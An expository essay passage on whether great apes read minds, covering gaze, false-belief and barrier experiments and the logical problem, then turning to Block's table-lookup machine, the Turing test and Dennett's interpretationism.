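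Mindreading, or theory of mind, is the ability to attribute mental states to others. A rat pressing a lever may have beliefs about pellets, but a mindreading chimpanzee would also have beliefs about another animal's mind. Tomasello counts great apes as rational agents partly because he thinks they understand the intentions behind others' actions.

### Begging from people and competing for food

David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. In the 1990s, most comparative psychologists thought that chimpanzees did not even understand what others see, largely because of experiments that Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published in 1996. In these experiments, chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees chose a person facing them over one facing away, but they begged about as often from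 a person with a bucket over their head as from one holding a bucket beside it. *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* (Halina 2015) explains that when the chimpanzees chose correctly, they seemed to be following a visible cue.

Chimpanzees rarely have to choose between two people to beg from, and Povinelli and Eddy needed hundreds of trials to teach them to do it. In 2004, Juliane Kaminski and two colleagues avoided this training by presenting one person at a time and comparing the chimpanzees' gestures across trials. These chimpanzees were more sensitive to whether the person could see them than Povinelli and Eddy's had been.

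Brian Hare and colleagues had already staged the contest between a dominant and a subordinate in 2000, because they thought chimpanzees might show more understanding when competing. The subordinates got more of the food that only they could see. Karen D'Arcy and Povinelli objected in 2002 that the dominant might simply have scared the subordinate away from the food both could see by approaching it. This was reasonable, since primatologists knew how subordinates react to dominants.

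Later experiments varied the cues. In one by Alicia Melis and colleagues, chimpanzees stealing food from a competitor preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one. The competitor's current gaze didn't show which tunnel was safer, so the chimpanzees had to take account of what the competitor *would* be able to see. As Halina notes, even Povinelli and his colleague Derek Penn accept that chimpanzees act as if they understand that others can see things, but they disagree with the experimenters about why chimpanzees act this way.

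### Films of a mistaken search

An ape that expects people to search wherever an object really is will make the wrong prediction when someone has a false belief about the object's location. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans had repeatedly failed false-belief tests until Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tried one that only required them to watch a film, reported in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016). An eye tracker recorded where 41 apes looked.

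In one film, an apelike character called Kong hides a rock in one of two boxes, then takes it away while a man is out of the room. The man returns and reaches towards the middle, so that his hand does not reveal which box he wants. There were two versions:

| What the man sees | What happens in his absence | Where he should search |
|---|---|---|
| Kong puts the rock in one box, then moves it to the other | Kong takes the rock away | The second box |
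| Kong puts the rock in one box | Kong moves it to the other box, then takes it away | The first box |

An ape that always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the last, would be right in only one version. According to Projeto GAP's *Humans aren't the only great apes that can 'read minds'*, 22 of the 30 apes that watched this film looked at the boxes when the man returned, and 17 of the 22 looked at the expected one. Random choices would produce a result at least that good less than one time in a hundred. A similar film shown to 40 apes gave similar results.

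Cecilia Heyes, who helped to devise the tests of belief and desire in rats, proposed a simpler explanation. The man wore a bright green shirt, and an ape might remember which box held the rock when it last saw the shirt. Seeing the shirt again might then make it look at that box. The ape would not need to know what the man believed, or even recognise him as a man. Heyes uses the term submentalizing for general processes, such as memory and attention, that produce behaviour that looks like mindreading.

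Heyes suggested replacing the man with an inanimate object that kept the same colours and movements. In *Submentalizing Cannot Explain Belief-Based Action Anticipation in Apes*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues report that the apes paid about as much attention to this film as to the original but showed no significant preference for the correct box. This counts against Heyes's explanation, but not decisively, because the apes made far fewer anticipatory looks in the new film, which makes a preference harder to detect.

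Other evidence also suggests that apes treat agents differently from objects. In an earlier study, apes expected a hand to follow an object it had reached for when the object changed places, but they didn't expect this of a mechanical claw. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, a 2017 paper by David Buttelmann and colleagues, reports a similar sensitivity to belief when apes had to help a person instead of just watching. The green shirt can't explain that result, so Heyes would need another general process to explain it.

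### The logical problem

Ruling out the green shirt does not show that the apes thought about belief. They may have used the rule that people search for things where they last saw them, with "saw" meaning only that their eyes were open and pointed at the thing. Povinelli and his colleagues argue that some such rule is always available. The philosopher Robert Lurz and others call this the logical problem, which runs roughly as follows:

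1. No animal can observe another's mental states directly. A mindreading ape has to infer that a rival sees the food from observable facts, such as the direction of the rival's eyes and the absence of a barrier.
2. To predict what the rival will do, the ape must also know that rivals who see food tend to take it.
3. Another ape could connect the same observable facts directly to the rival's behaviour, without any idea of seeing.
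4. Both apes would make the same prediction in every experiment that varies those facts.
5. Such experiments therefore cannot show that apes read minds.

The mindreader infers the rival's mental state (m) from the observable situation (s), then uses it to predict the rival's behaviour (b), so its reasoning runs s → m → b. The behaviour reader predicts b directly from s. The two apes would behave the same way in the experiment even though they think differently.

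Step 3 does not claim that the direct connection is likely. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk say that the problem is not mainly empirical, because anyone who knows that s leads to m and m leads to b can also know that s leads to b. They think the burden of proof is on those who want to add m.

### Learning about a barrier from one's own experience

Heyes suggested in 1998 that an experimenter could avoid the problem by giving the ape information that only its own experience could provide. Suppose an ape tries on two pairs of goggles that look alike from outside and finds that it can see through only one of them. It then meets a person wearing one of the pairs. The ape has never watched anyone wearing these goggles before, so it has had no chance to learn how wearers behave.

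Chimpanzees failed versions of this test in which they begged from people wearing visors or followed the gaze of people wearing masks. But Katja Karg and colleagues (2015) got a positive result when they made the test competitive. A chimpanzee could steal food from either of two boxes, and a human competitor would remove the food if she saw the chimpanzee trying to take it. The chimpanzee had learned that one lid was transparent and the other opaque, though both looked opaque from its side once they were down. It tended to choose the box with the opaque lid.

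In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined this idea with the false-belief film. They showed 47 apes a white cloth barrier for about five minutes, moving food and other objects behind it. For 23 apes the cloth was opaque. For the other 24 it was a mesh that looked the same from a distance but could be seen through close up. The next day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same film, in which the man hid behind such a barrier while Kong moved the rock and then took it away. The man should still think the rock was in the first box if the cloth was opaque, but if it was see-through, he should know that the rock was gone and have no reason to search either box.

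As the man reached towards the middle for six seconds, the experimenters measured how long each ape looked at each box and calculated a score:

(time on first box − time on other box) / (time on both boxes)

An ape that looked at the first box for three seconds and the other for one would score 0.5. Apes that knew the cloth as opaque scored significantly above zero, while the others did not, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033). However, only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box, 13 in one group and 17 in the other. The effect also appeared in only one of the two measures, since the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. Other researchers had found looking time to be the more consistent measure, but a larger replication would still help.

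An animal can fail such a test. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs did not use what they had learned about a barrier to judge what someone else could see.

Henley and Povinelli (2020), in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*, object that the apes still did not need the idea of seeing. They reconstruct the supposed reasoning premise by premise and delete every mention of sight. What remains is that the cloth does not block the line between an observer and an object behind it, that the man is behind the cloth, and that people move towards the last place an object went if nothing blocked that line. They say these premises are enough to predict where he will go. (In the film Kong finally took the rock away, so the last step needs adjusting, but this does not affect the objection.)

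They also describe an empty frame that an experimenter turns edge-on, so the ape can no longer see that it is empty. A man stands on one side and a banana lies on the other. An ape that remembered the frame was empty could work out that nothing stood between the man and the banana, without thinking about what the man could see.

Kano and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and accept that they cannot fully exclude it. But it requires a more sophisticated behaviour reader. The original rule, that people search where they last saw things, predicts the same looks from both groups because both watch the man do the same things. Under the new rule, the ape must learn about a line of sight from its own experience, apply that to someone else, and connect the man's search to what was in that line earlier rather than to where the rock is now.

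Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have described an intermediate possibility. A minimal mindreader keeps track of where an agent last encountered an object and expects the agent to act accordingly, even if the object has since moved. This gives many of the same predictions as attributing a belief about location, but would fail when someone is wrong about *what* an object is. A test involving a false belief about identity would therefore distinguish minimal mindreading from the fuller kind, whether or not the logical problem is solved.

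### Appearance and reality

Lurz thinks better experiments could solve the problem, but only if the ape has to consider how something looks to another animal when that differs from how it really is. His proposed test uses real yellow bananas, fake orange ones and a transparent red barrier that makes yellow things look orange. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that a dominant takes yellow bananas and ignores orange ones. It separately learns how the barrier changes colours by looking at toys through it. The subordinate then finds a real banana that the dominant can see only through the barrier. A mindreader should take it, expecting the dominant to mistake it for a fake. Lurz argues that a behaviour reader should leave it alone, because the dominant has a clear line of gaze to a yellow banana.

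Buckner replies in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* that this behaviour reader is too simple. A more sophisticated one could notice that yellow things behind the red barrier initially invite the same actions as orange things in the open, and class the two situations together. It would then expect the dominant to ignore the yellow banana for the same reason it ignores orange ones. Preventing the subordinate from handling anything behind the barrier would not rule out this explanation, because an animal that sees how a thing looks also sees what it might do with it.

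Lurz and Carla Krachun also designed a version in which containers distort the apparent size of grapes, to test whether a chimpanzee expects a competitor to pick the grape that *looks* larger. Roche points out in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection* that the chimpanzee could notice how the grapes look to itself and link that directly to what the competitor will do. *Nonhuman Mindreading*, one of Butterfill's teaching pages, raises the objection that an appearance can belong to the object. A camouflaged insect looks like a leaf to anyone, so predicting that a rival will ignore it may require knowledge of insects and leaves but not of minds.

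### Whether the experiments are severe tests

Halina thinks the search for one decisive experiment is a mistake. Mindreaders must always rely on observable signs, so one can always describe a direct link from those signs to behaviour. The philosopher Carl Hempel noticed the same thing about science in 1958. If a theory about electrons connects some observations to others, one could drop the electrons and keep the connections, but few people conclude from this that there is no evidence for electrons.

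This view rests on the whole collection of experiments. Chimpanzees treat closed eyes, a turned head and an opaque barrier alike, although these have little in common except that each stops someone from seeing. Lurz replies that they also share the lack of a direct line of gaze. In *Three Responses to the Logical Problem*, Butterfill accepts that the problem is sceptical but denies that this settles the matter in favour of mindreading. An animal might use several simple processes to track what others see across many situations, without representing seeing.

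Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, develops the argument with the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. A test is severe for a hypothesis if it would probably have produced contrary results had the hypothesis been false. If a runner weighs 50 kilograms before and after a marathon, on a scale that registers only whole kilograms, the readings are good evidence that the runner did not lose five kilograms, because the scale would have shown it. The readings also fit the claim that the runner lost less than half a kilogram, but they are poor evidence for it, because they would probably have been the same if it were false.

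Halina argues that the ape experiments are severe tests of the mindreading hypothesis, because it predicted their results in advance and could have failed each time. They are not severe tests of the behaviour-reading hypothesis, because its defenders accept either result and add a suitable rule afterwards. Halina compares this to shooting at a board and then drawing the target around the holes. An alternative should count as a serious rival only if it has independent evidence, as did D'Arcy and Povinelli's suggestion that the dominant chimpanzee had frightened the subordinate one.

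This is a good objection to inventing a new rule for every experiment. But it does not show that the tests are severe in the way that matters most, because they would not reveal that mindreading was false if apes were tracking lines of gaze instead. The statistics in each experiment make it unlikely that chance alone produced the difference between conditions, but tracking lines of gaze would produce the same difference. Line of gaze is also a fairly definite hypothesis that makes its own predictions, so the severe-test argument is weaker against it than against a loose collection of rules.

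### What counts as representing sight

Buckner thinks experiments alone will not end the dispute, because the two sides have not agreed on what it takes to represent a mental state. People recognise cows by their shape, mooing and smell, so a horse in a good enough costume, with recorded moos and some manure, would fool almost anyone. This does not show that people lack the concept of a cow and think only about shapes, sounds and smells. A sceptic about ape mindreading has to explain why the case is different for apes that recognise seeing by its outward signs.

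On some theories, what a mental state represents depends on its function. Chimpanzees track other animals' lines of gaze only because those animals can see. If their rivals had been blind and found food by touch, chimpanzees would have had no use for tracking their eyes. So a state that responds only to line of gaze might already represent seeing, which would make mindreading fairly easy to achieve.

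Buckner prefers a stricter criterion, adapted from Fred Dretske. An animal represents seeing, and not just its current signs, if it is disposed to learn new signs and revise old ones to track seeing better. It should also be able to use a new sign outside the context where it learned it. For example, a chimpanzee that discovered in a food contest that a certain cloth blocks a rival's view should gesture less to a person standing behind that cloth. A chimpanzee with separate rules for each situation would not make this connection. The barrier experiments are a step in this direction, since the apes learned about a new material from their own experience and applied what they learned to someone else.

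A chimpanzee with a general concept of a clear line of gaze might also pass. But if it learned that concept by looking, applied it to new materials and used it wherever seeing matters, it would be hard to say what it lacked. One could say it lacks the idea that seeing is an experience, but that is a much more demanding standard, and none of these experiments was meant to test it.

### Human infants and adults

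Roche notes that the logical problem applies to any primate that does not use language, including humans. A small child who expects the dog to run after a bone may think that the dog sees the bone, or only that the dog's eyes are open and pointing that way. In 2011, Atsushi Senju and colleagues used blindfolds to give 18-month-old infants a test much like the barrier experiment. Infants who had worn an opaque blindfold expected a blindfolded person to search in the wrong place, and infants who had worn a see-through one did not. If Henley and Povinelli's objection works against the ape experiment, the same deletions should work against this one.

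Adults can say what they think someone else believes, and why. This makes it much less plausible that they follow only the simplest behaviour rules, but speech is also behaviour, and a sceptic could add rules for producing it. So the argument logically rules out experimental proof of mindreading in everyone. Since adults clearly do read minds, the fact that a behaviour-reading account is available isn't by itself a good reason to reject mindreading.

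The evidence that others think about minds is stronger for people than for apes. Each adult knows at first hand what it is to think about someone else's beliefs, and Sober's argument from common causes makes it reasonable to infer that other people do the same. The argument is weaker for apes because they are more distant relatives. Povinelli hypothesises that other primates inherited ways of responding to regularities in behaviour, and that only humans evolved the ability to reinterpret those regularities in terms of minds. If so, the older abilities we share with apes would be little evidence that apes also have the newer one.

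The films are also an unreliable test of mindreading in humans. Kano and colleagues report that attempts to replicate the infant version, with both infants and adults, mostly succeeded when the person saw the object move to the second box but failed when the person did not. Adults understand false beliefs, so an individual that fails to look at the right box may still understand them.

### Bonobos with an ignorant partner

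Most of these experiments test whether apes notice what others know. An ape could do that by keeping a record of what its rival has seen, without representing that someone is ignorant. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, recognize ignorance in others. Each watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. The bonobo would get the food if a second person, its partner, found it. During the hiding, either a solid barrier or one with a window stood between the partner and the cups. The partner then waited ten seconds, whatever the bonobo did, before choosing a cup.

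Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. The bonobos pointed sooner and more often when the partner had not seen the hiding. The odds of pointing in the window trials were 0.29 times the odds in the other trials, so a bonobo that pointed in 80 per cent of trials with an ignorant partner would point in about 54 per cent with a knowledgeable one. Michigan Public (2025) quotes the primatologist Catherine Crockford as saying at least two of the three bonobos showed the effect. Crockford and colleagues had earlier found that wild chimpanzees give more alarm calls about a snake when others nearby do not know about it. Fear could not explain the difference in the bonobo experiment, and the partner behaved the same way after both kinds of hiding.

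Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, argue that the bonobos may have had no view about the partner's mind in the ignorance trials. A prisoner who sees a stranger pass the window might point to a key outside because it could help, without any idea of what the stranger knows. An ape that understood ignorance should also predict what an ignorant person will do. It should be surprised, for example, if that person finds food on the first guess among 50 hiding places. In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye say that other research makes it a better explanation that the bonobos understood their partner's ignorance, but agree that their experiment alone cannot rule out Royka and Santos's explanation.

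Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, proposes that reward explains the bonobos' pointing. In practice trials, the bonobos learned that when the partner had watched the hiding, food arrived without pointing. The window trials were almost the same, so the bonobos had little reason to point. When the partner had not watched, he would find the food by guessing only a third of the time, so they had more reason to point. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned during the test, but this does not rule out learning from practice or from years of contact with people. In 2020, Tauzin and colleagues had tested more apes in a new situation, and those apes did not adjust their pointing to a partner's ignorance.

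The logical problem also applies here, because a bonobo could be following a rule to point whenever something has blocked the partner's view of the hiding. The experiment shows that bonobos adapt their communication to what a partner has had the chance to see, but not whether they think of the partner as ignorant.

### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Understanding others' beliefs may be connected with assessing one's own. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that introspection is mindreading applied to oneself, though Lurz and Krachun treat the two as separate abilities. If they are separate, an ape might assess its own reasons well without understanding anyone else's.

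In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues gave chimpanzees conflicting clues about which box held food. Some clues were strong, such as seeing the food, and others were weaker. The chimpanzees generally kept their first choice when the new clue for the other box was weaker than the old one, and switched when it was stronger. A formal model of rational belief revision predicted this pattern.

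In the last of five experiments, the chimpanzees discovered that an earlier clue had been misleading. According to ScienceAlert, an apparent piece of apple turned out to be a picture, or the object rattling in the box turned out to be a rock. The chimpanzees then changed their choice more often. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater because it removes a reason for a belief without being direct evidence against the belief. Responding to one seems to require thinking about the evidence itself. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, contrasts this with an amoeba following chemical signals to food. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate conflicting evidence reflectively.

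If that is right, chimpanzees come close to rational agency in Sebo's sense. But a simpler process could also produce the switch. Suppose one of two boxes holds an apple, and a faint clue makes box 2 twice as likely to hold it as box 1. Box 1 then rattles, which is ten times as likely if the apple is inside as if it is not. The odds are now 5 to 1 in favour of box 1. Then the experimenter takes a stone out of box 1. The stone would have made the box rattle wherever the apple was, so the rattle no longer favours either box. If a stone is equally likely to be in box 1 whether or not the apple is, the odds return to 2 to 1 in favour of box 2, and the chimpanzee should switch to it.

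This calculation requires a world model that includes apples, stones and the noises they make, but no representation of the chimpanzee's own beliefs or its reasons for them. The fit with a formal model does not show whether chimpanzees have such a representation, because two systems can revise their choices in the same way by different procedures.

Even so, the calculation is more demanding than a general loss of confidence. A chimpanzee that merely became wary after any surprise would also abandon clues unrelated to the stone. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) tested 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs with one reliable and one unreliable informant, and all three groups responded unselectively, though to different degrees. A selective response from chimpanzees would therefore be impressive, and good evidence that they revise beliefs in light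 of reasons, which is one part of rational agency. But the calculation with the stone is also selective, and it doesn't involve assessing one's own beliefs.

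## A machine that converses from a table of stored replies

A sceptic about mindreading in apes can always add another rule linking what an ape sees to what it does. With enough rules, a system would have a ready-made response to every situation it could meet. Ned Block imagined such a machine to challenge the idea that anything able to converse like a person must be able to think.

### Turing's proposal

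The mathematician Alan Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by asking whether machines can think. He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", finding it would take an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. So he replaced the question with a game, now known as the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if judges often mistake it for the person.

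Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes. He thought doing well in the game was sufficient for a machine to count as thinking, but not necessary. A machine might do something that should count as thinking but lose the game because people think very differently.

Turing wanted his test to replace the question of whether machines can think, and he did not define "think". But a behaviourist could turn the test into a definition, and Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against doing so. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

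Block first made the definition as strong as he could. Mentioning judges would make a machine's intelligence depend on how gullible they were. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords, so "My father is afraid of everybody" would produce a stock question about fathers. Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore left out the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning minds.

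He also based the definition on what a system *can* do, because people who are paralysed, or who choose to play dumb, may not reply sensibly but still have the capacity. Intelligence, or at least the conversational kind, is then the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

This definition avoids a standard objection to behaviourism, that a good enough actor could behave like someone in pain without feeling any. It is much harder to see how anyone could perfectly fake intelligence, but Block's machine is meant to be an example of something that behaves intelligently without being intelligent.

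### A stored reply for every conversation

Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Block imagines a very large team that lists every one in which one side's replies make sense. To keep that side consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had mentioned a similar machine in 1956.

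The argument runs as follows:

1. According to the definition, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone types is intelligent.
2. The machine has this capacity for conversations of up to an hour, and a longer list would give it the capacity for any other fixed length.
3. The machine is logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction.
4. The machine is not intelligent. All it does is find a matching entry and type the next line.
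5. The definition is therefore false.

Block also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, a person and a machine could behave alike in every possible situation, yet only the person might be thinking.

Premise 4 is the most open to dispute. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and supports this with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he plays brilliantly without needing to know any strategy. Once we learn how Jones does it, we stop treating his moves as evidence of his ability.

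Block does not say exactly what the machine is missing, beyond a certain "richness" of processing. But one can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better definition. Block also does not require a thinker to process information as humans do. Psychologism only requires that some kinds of processing are too simple to count as intelligent. If Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinistic to deny their intelligence because their psychology differed from ours.

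One might object that people could detect the machine because it could not discuss this morning's news, but Block replies that an intelligent person can also be out of touch, like a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. One might also object that the machine would fail a test that ran longer than its programmers planned, but nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years either.

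If the argument works, it refutes any behaviourist view that a pattern of actual and possible conversation is enough for thought. Block extends it to bodily behaviour by imagining a robot whose senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs, so programmers could list a response to every sequence. The argument also counts against a version of functionalism based only on inputs and outputs. It does not refute functionalists who require the right organisation of inner states, or psychologists who study behaviour without claiming it is all there is to the mind. It also leaves open whether a good conversation is *evidence* of thought.

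### Whether the thinking belongs to the authors

Block says that all the intelligence the machine displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun and put it on the list. A chess program, by contrast, can find a winning line that its programmer never considered.

The programmers who wrote the replies explain why the replies are so good, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. It is unintelligent because it does so little with what the judge types.

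McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that a complete table could also be made from a program that models a mind. Suppose that a program could accurately model Aunt Bertha's psychology and that it would have beliefs if she did. A compiler, which translates programs and can rewrite them to run faster, may replace a loop that runs three times with three copies of the loop's contents. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, a compiler could in principle unroll the whole model into a vast set of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, reply with that", which would be Block's table. McDermott asks at what point in this process the intelligence would have disappeared, and sees no plausible answer.

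The lack of a clear point does not show that nothing has changed, since a cup of tea goes cold with no moment when it stops being hot. Another difficulty is that the compiler has to work out what the model would have said in each conversation, which seems to require running the model or doing something equivalent. If so, any thinking may have happened while the compiler was making the table, and the table would be a recording of it. McDermott calls the compiler's rules mindless, but equally mindless rules run the original model, which he supposes to have beliefs.

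McDermott treats a table written by people as a kind of recording. He imagines actors who play Aunt Bertha in conversation with the judge. At first they reply live, then they prepare replies to every possible remark one step ahead, then two steps, and eventually for the whole hour. He sees no stage at which the judge stops talking to the actors. His argument about the compiler makes premise 4 less obviously true, but it does not show that the table thinks.

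### The size of the table

Someone who types five characters a second for an hour makes 18,000 keystrokes. With 26 letters and a space, the number of possible strings is

27¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁵⁷⁶⁴

or roughly a 1 followed by 25,764 zeros. The observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Most of these strings are gibberish, so a table of sensible conversations would be smaller. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that a conversation contains a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. McDermott allows the judge up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, and estimates about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. Over fifty exchanges this comes to 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, though McDermott gives about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. No table of any of these sizes could exist, so the differences between the estimates hardly matter.

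The table would also have to store timings. If the judge asks for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203, Aunt Bertha should take longer over the second calculation. Sternberg used response times to work out how people search their memories, but the judge could not use them to expose this machine, because its programmers could store a suitable delay with each reply.

Block thinks the physical impossibility is irrelevant because a definition of intelligence has to hold in every possible case, so one imaginary exception refutes it. He is right if the behaviourist is offering a definition. But Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, read Turing as claiming only that a machine that does well in the game *actually* thinks. On that reading, the claim is about the actual world, so a machine that could not exist in our universe does not refute it.

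*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) calculates how soon a judge could expose a table that fits in the universe. It assumes the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, which is a generous limit. English text carries about one bit per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible strings of n characters. This number passes 10²⁰⁰ when n is about 670, or around 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the limit were 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, 800 words would be enough to exceed it.

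A machine might still get lucky with the questions it receives. Suppose that a judge holds k conversations, chosen at random from all the possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. If it could do so in at most half of all possible conversations, Shieber shows that the probability of such a good result is less than

e^(−k/16)

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Real judges do not choose at random, and a designer who can guess their favourite questions can prepare for them. A judge who wants to expose a table should therefore be unpredictable.

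Shieber's calculation rules out a machine that stores all its replies, but not every unintelligent machine. Block suggests combining a modest table with tricks like ELIZA's, since real people also misread questions, get bored and ramble. McDermott doubts this would work. A program could store the judge's name and use the same branch of the table for Pradeep and Michio, but these changes barely reduce a number like 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. Reducing it enough would probably require solving hard problems about language and reasoning, and the resulting program would no longer be obviously unintelligent.

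Block also describes a much more compact machine that works out a person's replies by simulating all their neurons, and suggests that it might not think either. He later told Shieber that this suggestion went too far. The table is a more convincing example because its processing is simple, but that simplicity also makes it impossibly large. The table can refute a definition, but it is not a serious explanation of how any real machine holds a long, unpredictable conversation.

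### Why a finite test needs a limit on the machine

Shieber's random sampling supports a conclusion about most conversations, but not about every one. In 1956, Edward Moore considered an experimenter who can choose a machine's inputs and observe its outputs but cannot look inside. He proved that even if the machine has a finite number of internal states, no finite experiment can settle how it would behave in every situation unless that number has a known limit. For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would give the same results but behave differently in a further experiment.

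To see why, imagine a box with one button and a lamp. Someone presses the button four times, and the lamp flashes green each time. The box may always flash green, which requires only one internal state. Or it may be counting the presses and flash red on the fifth, which requires five states, one for each press it has to tell apart.

If the experimenter knows that the box has no more than five states, one more green flash is enough to show that it will always flash green. The box was in some state at the start and after each of the five presses, so across those six occasions it must have been in one state at least twice. From then on it can only repeat what it has already done, which is flash green. If the limit were ten states, the experimenter would need ten presses. With no limit, the box could still flash red after a million green flashes.

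If the box has more than one button, the experimenter may also need a way to return it to its initial state. Suppose that pressing A first makes the box flash green on every press, but pressing B first makes it flash red on the next press. Someone who starts with A will never see the red flash unless they can reset the box. If they can, and the box has at most five states, they can try all 32 sequences of five presses, resetting the box before each one. If every flash is green, the box will always flash green, whichever buttons anyone presses.

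In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow extended this approach to more complicated machines. They showed how to construct a finite set of tests that establishes whether a real machine behaves exactly as specified. Their method requires a complete description of the specified behavior, a limit on the number of states in the real machine and a reliable way to reset it. The set of tests is usually much smaller than the set of all input sequences up to the required length.

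These conditions are hard to meet outside engineering. A device with only 1,000 bits of memory can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹, so it could count far beyond the length of any test before it changed its behaviour. Animals also can't be reset. Fabre's wasp might have pulled her cricket straight in on the forty-first trial, and nobody could return her to the state she was in before the first. Researchers who generalise from a finite test to every situation therefore have to assume something about the system, for instance that it contains no elaborate counter that would later change its behaviour.

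Even complete success would establish only behavioural equivalence. For example, a box that repeatedly counts to five and flashes green at every number behaves exactly like one that flashes green without counting.

### The case for interpretationism

Interpretationists think that if two systems would behave alike in all possible situations, there is no further question whether only one of them has beliefs. Dennett has developed this view most fully. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

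People who play against a chess computer usually take the intentional stance. They expect it to protect its queen, though they know nothing about its code. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if this stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in great detail.

Dennett argues that the intentional stance counts only where it predicts better than simpler alternatives, as it does with people. This is his reply to the worry that one could ascribe beliefs to anything. We could say that a lectern believes it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there, but that would add nothing to what we can already predict about lecterns.

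Dennett also thinks that beliefs are more than a convenience for observers who know too little physics, because an observer without the idea of belief would miss a pattern that is really there. He imagines a Martian who lacks that idea but can predict the movement of every particle on Earth. A woman learns by telephone that her husband is on the way home with his boss, and she asks him to buy wine. A human who hears the call can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, and would be amazed that the human managed it so easily.

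In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explains what makes a pattern real. Data contain a pattern if there is a more economical way to describe them than listing every detail. Imagine a picture made of 900 black or white dots in regular stripes, with some dots flipped at random. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. One could instead describe the stripes, which takes very little space, and then record which dots are exceptions. If e is the proportion of flipped dots, information theory puts the cost of recording them at about

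900 × [−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)]

Specifying which dots are wrong takes 73 bits if 1 per cent of them are, 422 if 10 per cent are and 730 if 25 per cent are. At 50 per cent it takes the full 900, so describing the stripes saves nothing and the pattern has gone. An imperfect pattern can therefore be real, just as people can have beliefs without always acting sensibly on them. Two observers may also find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions. Dennett accepts that there may then be no fact about which pattern is the true one.

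In its favor, this view explains how we can ascribe beliefs to one another so successfully without examining anyone's brain, and why Block's Martians would count as thinkers whatever was inside them. It also allows us to revise first impressions. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it would refuse to eat, we predict its behavior poorly by assuming it wants that food, so an interpretationist can treat the devaluation test as evidence about what the rat wants.

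Block's table is a harder case for an interpretationist. The prediction that it will reply as Aunt Bertha would is vastly shorter than a list of its entries, so the pattern in its replies is real by Dennett's criterion. A consistent interpretationist could accept that the machine has her beliefs, and say that we are reluctant to agree because we cannot properly imagine anything so large.

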